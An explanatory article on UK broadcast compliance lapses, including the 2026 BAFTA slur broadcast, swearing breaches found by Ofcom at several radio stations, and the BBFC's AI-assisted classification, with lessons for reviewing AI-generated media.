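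Once a word has been broadcast, the presenter can only apologise for it, and some presenters don't. RadioToday's *Talk in breach after radio guest drops a C-bomb before lunch* describes a live discussion in September 2025 in which a guest used one of the strongest swear words at 11.44am. The presenter seemed taken aback, but nobody apologised.

Ofcom reviews every complaint it receives and investigates if a programme may have broken its Broadcasting Code. It can also act on its own initiative, and *Sanction decision Salaam Radio Limited* mentions that Ofcom monitored one station's output in 2024. The process can be slow. On one afternoon in October 2023, the community station Salaam BCR twice broadcast a 38-minute recorded address containing antisemitic hate speech. Ofcom published its finding a year later and announced a £3,500 fine in July 2025, according to its *Broadcaster fined for antisemitic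 hate speech* (2025).

Most of the cases below concern a rule against the strongest swear words on television before 9pm and on radio when children are particularly likely to be listening.

### The BAFTA broadcast

The BBC had much longer than a few seconds to check its coverage of the British Academy Film Awards on 22 February 2026. The programme aired on a two-hour delay, and the team had to cut the ceremony from about three hours to two, according to RTÉ's *BBC breached editorial standards with BAFTA slur broadcast* (2026). Such a delay is usual for these awards, according to WYSU's *BAFTAs apologize after guest with Tourette syndrome uses racial slur during ceremony* (2026).

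One of the guests was John Davidson, a campaigner with Tourette syndrome, which can make people shout words involuntarily. He shouted a racial slur while the actors Michael B. Jordan and Delroy Lindo were presenting an award, and the BBC broadcast the slur. About ten minutes later he shouted it again. This time the production team recognised it and cut it immediately.

The BBC's Executive Complaints Unit found that the broadcast had breached the corporation's standards. It accepted that the breach was a mistake, because the first slur was "extremely indistinct" and the team had no reason to leave it in deliberately while removing the second (Cooper-Fiske, 2026, *BBC found to have breached editorial standards over Bafta racial slur*).

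The BBC and the organisers knew that Davidson might shout offensive words, so surprise doesn't explain the miss well. They had arranged to brief the audience, prepared lines for the host and agreed that the BBC would edit out swearing, according to TheWrap's *BBC Director General Explains How ‘Sinners’ Slur Made It Into BAFTAs Broadcast* (2026). Reviewers of AI outputs often know less in advance about what kind of harm to expect and who is likely to cause it. Cutting an hour from the programme may have taken some of the team's attention, but the complaints unit's finding suggests that the main problem was the sound.

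The team then missed a chance to remove the second harmful moment. Someone told them about a racial slur, but they thought this meant the one they had already cut. They would have been less likely to confuse the two if that person had named the award or given a time. A company that receives a report about a long recording should ask when the harm occurs, then check that moment even if someone has already removed something similar.

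The recording stayed on the BBC's streaming service, iPlayer, for more than 12 hours because staff were unsure whether the word was audible. The complaints unit called the delay a serious mistake because some viewers might hear what staff could not. Taking the recording down while staff decided would have been safer.

The unit's argument is stronger for recordings with a large audience. The table assumes a million listeners, each with the same independent chance of recognising an indistinct word.

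| Chance that one person recognises the word | Chance that at least one of five checkers does | People in the audience who recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10,000 |
| 10% | 41% | 100,000 |
| 50% | 97% | 500,000 |

If only one person in a hundred would recognise the word, five checkers will probably all miss it, yet 10,000 people in the audience will hear it. Checkers who share a room and loudspeakers will do even worse than the figures in the table, because their chances of catching the word aren't independent. Listening to each microphone separately might help more than adding another checker. In a private call with an AI assistant, though, the caller may be no more likely than the reviewer to recognise the word.

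Screen Daily (2026) reports that the BBC promised to plan better for risks at live events, monitor broadcasts effectively and give clearer instructions for removing programmes from iPlayer. Monitoring gives staff another chance to hear a slur, but they may miss it again if the sound is poor. One person would need the entire delay to play the finished two-hour programme in full, but four people could each check a quarter of it in 30 minutes.

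Ofcom had received 129 complaints about the broadcast by 2 March, according to its *Freedom of Information request* (2026). It closed them without ruling on the programme, because viewers normally have to complete the BBC's complaints process first.

### Trusting a label

On a Saturday afternoon in April 2026, Sabras Radio, a Leicester station that specialises in South Asian music, played "MF Gabhru!" by Karan Aujla, which contains 18 uses of a strong swear word in Punjabi and English. Unlike the BBC's team, who listened and failed to recognise a word, the presenter relied on his belief that the track was a radio edit, according to the station's explanation in RadioToday's *Sabras Radio found in breach over offensive lyrics* (2026).

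Even a partial check would probably have caught this. If the 18 uses were spread evenly over a three-minute song, a listener would hear one every ten seconds. But a checker who understood only English could miss the Punjabi uses.

Sabras had made a similar mistake before. Ofcom's *Urban Asian* (2023) describes a chart show in June 2022 that played another song by Aujla and one that used a racial slur 16 times. The presenter had recognised the lead artists' names and included the songs without vetting them carefully. The station suspended him and the programme, and told Ofcom it was confident this would prevent another breach. After the 2026 breach, the station temporarily banned presenters from using their own music storage devices. The ban is a better remedy than suspending one person, if someone checks the songs in the station's own collection.

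Broadcasters also mix up their own edited versions. Absolute Radio made separate versions of a recorded show for radio and for its podcast, then broadcast the wrong one, according to RadioToday's *Offensive language complaints upheld for Absolute Radio and GHR*. ITV2 removed the swearing from a programme's soundtrack, but someone made the subtitles from the wrong version, according to Ofcom's *Gordon Ramsay’s Food Stars USA* (2026). Viewers who used subtitles saw two strong swear words at 8.25am. A reviewer who played the whole programme with the subtitles off would have missed them.

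A company reviewing generated media could prevent some of these mix-ups by storing a fingerprint of each file the reviewer approved and releasing only files that match. It would need to approve subtitles, dubbed soundtracks and shortened versions separately.

Reviewers can also approve a script and miss a problem that lies outside the words. In April 2026, Nation Radio London aired a 28-second advert for Havering Residents Association after Radiocentre had cleared the script. RadioToday's *Cleared radio advert ends with Ofcom breach* (2026) explains that the association was a registered political party with candidates in an election two weeks later, so the advert was prohibited as political advertising. The wording sounded like ordinary local publicity, so listening more carefully wouldn't have helped. Whoever cleared it needed to know who the advertiser was, much as Meta's reviewers needed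 to know whether the woman in the Instagram video was real.

### Hearing something else

The team at Capital Breakfast, a national radio show, checked a recorded interview that included a medley of the guests' songs but missed a swear word in one of them. The station's owner, Global, told Ofcom that the word wasn't clearly audible and that the team "believed the lyric was something else entirely", according to RadioToday's *Ofcom finds Capital Breakfast in breach over offensive language* (2024). People who hear a harmless phrase in an unclear passage may well hear the same phrase on a second listen. A new listener or a copy of the lyrics would be a better check.

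Listeners may struggle to hear a word clearly even when they know what it is. Ofcom's *Drive Time with James Levett* (2023) concerns a song with one strong swear word on WCR FM, a community station in Wolverhampton. After a complaint, staff replayed the broadcast several times and couldn't make out the word. They found it obscure even after reading the lyrics, but Ofcom considered it clearly audible.

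The two sides may have differed in their equipment, their familiarity with the song or what they expected to hear. Whatever the cause, several careful replays did not show that other listeners would miss the word. Reviewers of generated speech should check the script when there is one, as they would check a singer's lyrics.

A distracted listener can miss a word that is easy to hear. In Ofcom's *Waves Radio Decision* (2023), a presenter explained that he missed an offensive lyric in a new song because he was thinking about what to say next. When he played the song again later in the show, he heard the lyric and faded the song out at once. He would probably have caught it beforehand if he had listened to the song before the show, with nothing else to do.

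In 2019, Capital broadcast a recorded prank call containing a strong swear word at 6.10am, and the presenter apologised about 20 minutes later. The station played the same recording again at 8.15am (RadioToday, *Capital’s Roman Kemp in trouble for repeated swear words*, 2019). Staff already knew about the swearing by then, but nobody had stopped the recording from going out again. Automatic matching against a list of banned files would prevent this without anyone having to listen to the recording again.

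### When nobody hears the output

Checking recordings in advance can't prevent accidental broadcasts. Drystone Radio, a community station in Yorkshire, had technical trouble during live rugby commentary in March 2026. The presenter, who believed he was off air, phoned colleagues to fix it, and the station broadcast the calls, including five uses of a strong swear word. RadioToday's *Breach for Drystone Radio over offensive language* (2026) reports that the station blamed a technical error involving an outside supplier.

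Two months later, Radio Caroline falsely announced the death of King Charles III. Ofcom's *The Barry Marsh Show* (2026) describes how a member of staff doing maintenance played emergency recordings out of curiosity, not in response to an emergency, and the recordings interrupted the live programme. The presenter was working remotely and couldn't hear the station's output. The station director was monitoring it but was on a call when the announcement went out. The station took about 30 minutes to broadcast an apology.

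Both stations needed a person or software to check what listeners were receiving. A company running a voice assistant should similarly test the sound that reaches callers, because checking the reply the model generated won't detect a fault that plays the wrong recording instead.

### Why complaints don't give a miss rate

The number of complaints depends on publicity and who was listening, as well as how serious the harm was. Ofcom received two complaints about the BAFTA broadcast on the day and 80 the next day, when the incident was in the news. It received only two about the false announcement of the King's death.

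A lack of complaints is even harder to interpret. Ofcom received no complaints about offensive language on BBC Radio 2 between mid-February and mid-August 2026, according to its *Offensive language complaints BBC Radio 2*. The station may have broadcast no offensive language, or listeners may have missed it, not bothered to complain, or complained to the BBC, as Ofcom's rules normally require them to do first.

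Many of the cases above came to light because of a single complaint, including both Sabras cases and those at WCR FM, ITV2 and Capital Breakfast. This suggests that similar incidents often go unreported. If each incident drew half a complaint on average, and listeners decided independently whether to complain, about 61% of incidents would draw no complaints, 30% one and 9% more. The regulator would never hear about most incidents, and most of those it did hear about would have drawn a single complaint. These cases aren't a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate the true average.

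A miss rate also requires a count of the harm that checkers caught. Edit notes record what checkers removed, while complaints show only part of the harm that aired. If a broadcaster's notes list 400 swear words cut in a year and complaints identify four others that aired, the miss rate is at least about 1%. If only one in ten of the swear words that aired led to a complaint, then 40 aired and the miss rate is about 9%.

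Ofcom could get a better estimate by reviewing a random sample of broadcasts. It already uses an AI translator with its broadcast recording service when complaints arrive, according to its *Supporting and harnessing AI innovation safely*. RadioToday's *Ofcom to test AI on broadcast news* (2026) reports that Ofcom also plans to test whether language models can help analyse news content at scale. Software could transcribe thousands of hours of daytime radio and search for swear words, and people could check the matches. The software would probably miss indistinct words like the first slur at the BAFTAs, so people would also need to listen to some recordings in full.

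### Film and video classification

The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) gives films and videos age ratings, traditionally after its examiners have watched each work in full. Streaming services have far larger catalogues than cinemas, so the BBFC lets Amazon's Prime Video rate its own titles, then audits the service's decisions and trains the service's staff.

For the UK launch of HBO Max in March 2026, the BBFC used an AI tool to help classify the whole catalogue. The tool highlighted possible issues such as violence, nudity and strong language for review by officers, who chose the final ratings, according to the trade publication IBC. The BBFC had first tested the tool against the nine main types of content it considers, according to Broadcast.

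The work took six months, while the BBFC estimated that its previous method would have taken compliance officers 1,570 working days. These figures can't be compared directly because the first is calendar time and the second is labour. Six months has about 125 working days, so 12 or 13 full-time officers could have done 1,570 days of work in the same period. The actual saving depends on how many hours officers spent using the AI tool.

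Relying on a tool to mark suspect scenes is less risky for age ratings than for finding every violation, because a rating often depends on the strongest material in a film. If a film has five equally violent scenes and the tool independently has an 80% chance of marking each one, it will mark at least one 99.97% of the time, which may be enough for the right rating. If the film has only one such scene, the chance is 80%. Officers may also need to watch much more than the marked scenes to judge a film's theme and tone, which can build up gradually.

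The BBFC also wants to use its AI tool Mira on social media video. Mira records the strength, severity and timing of possible issues, and the BBFC expects it to detect details that people could miss. An age rating can still be right if the tool overlooks one of several similar scenes, but moderators often have to find a single brief violation. Good results on age ratings would therefore be weak evidence that Mira misses little in moderation. A fair test would count how many individual violations it marks in videos that people have already watched in full.
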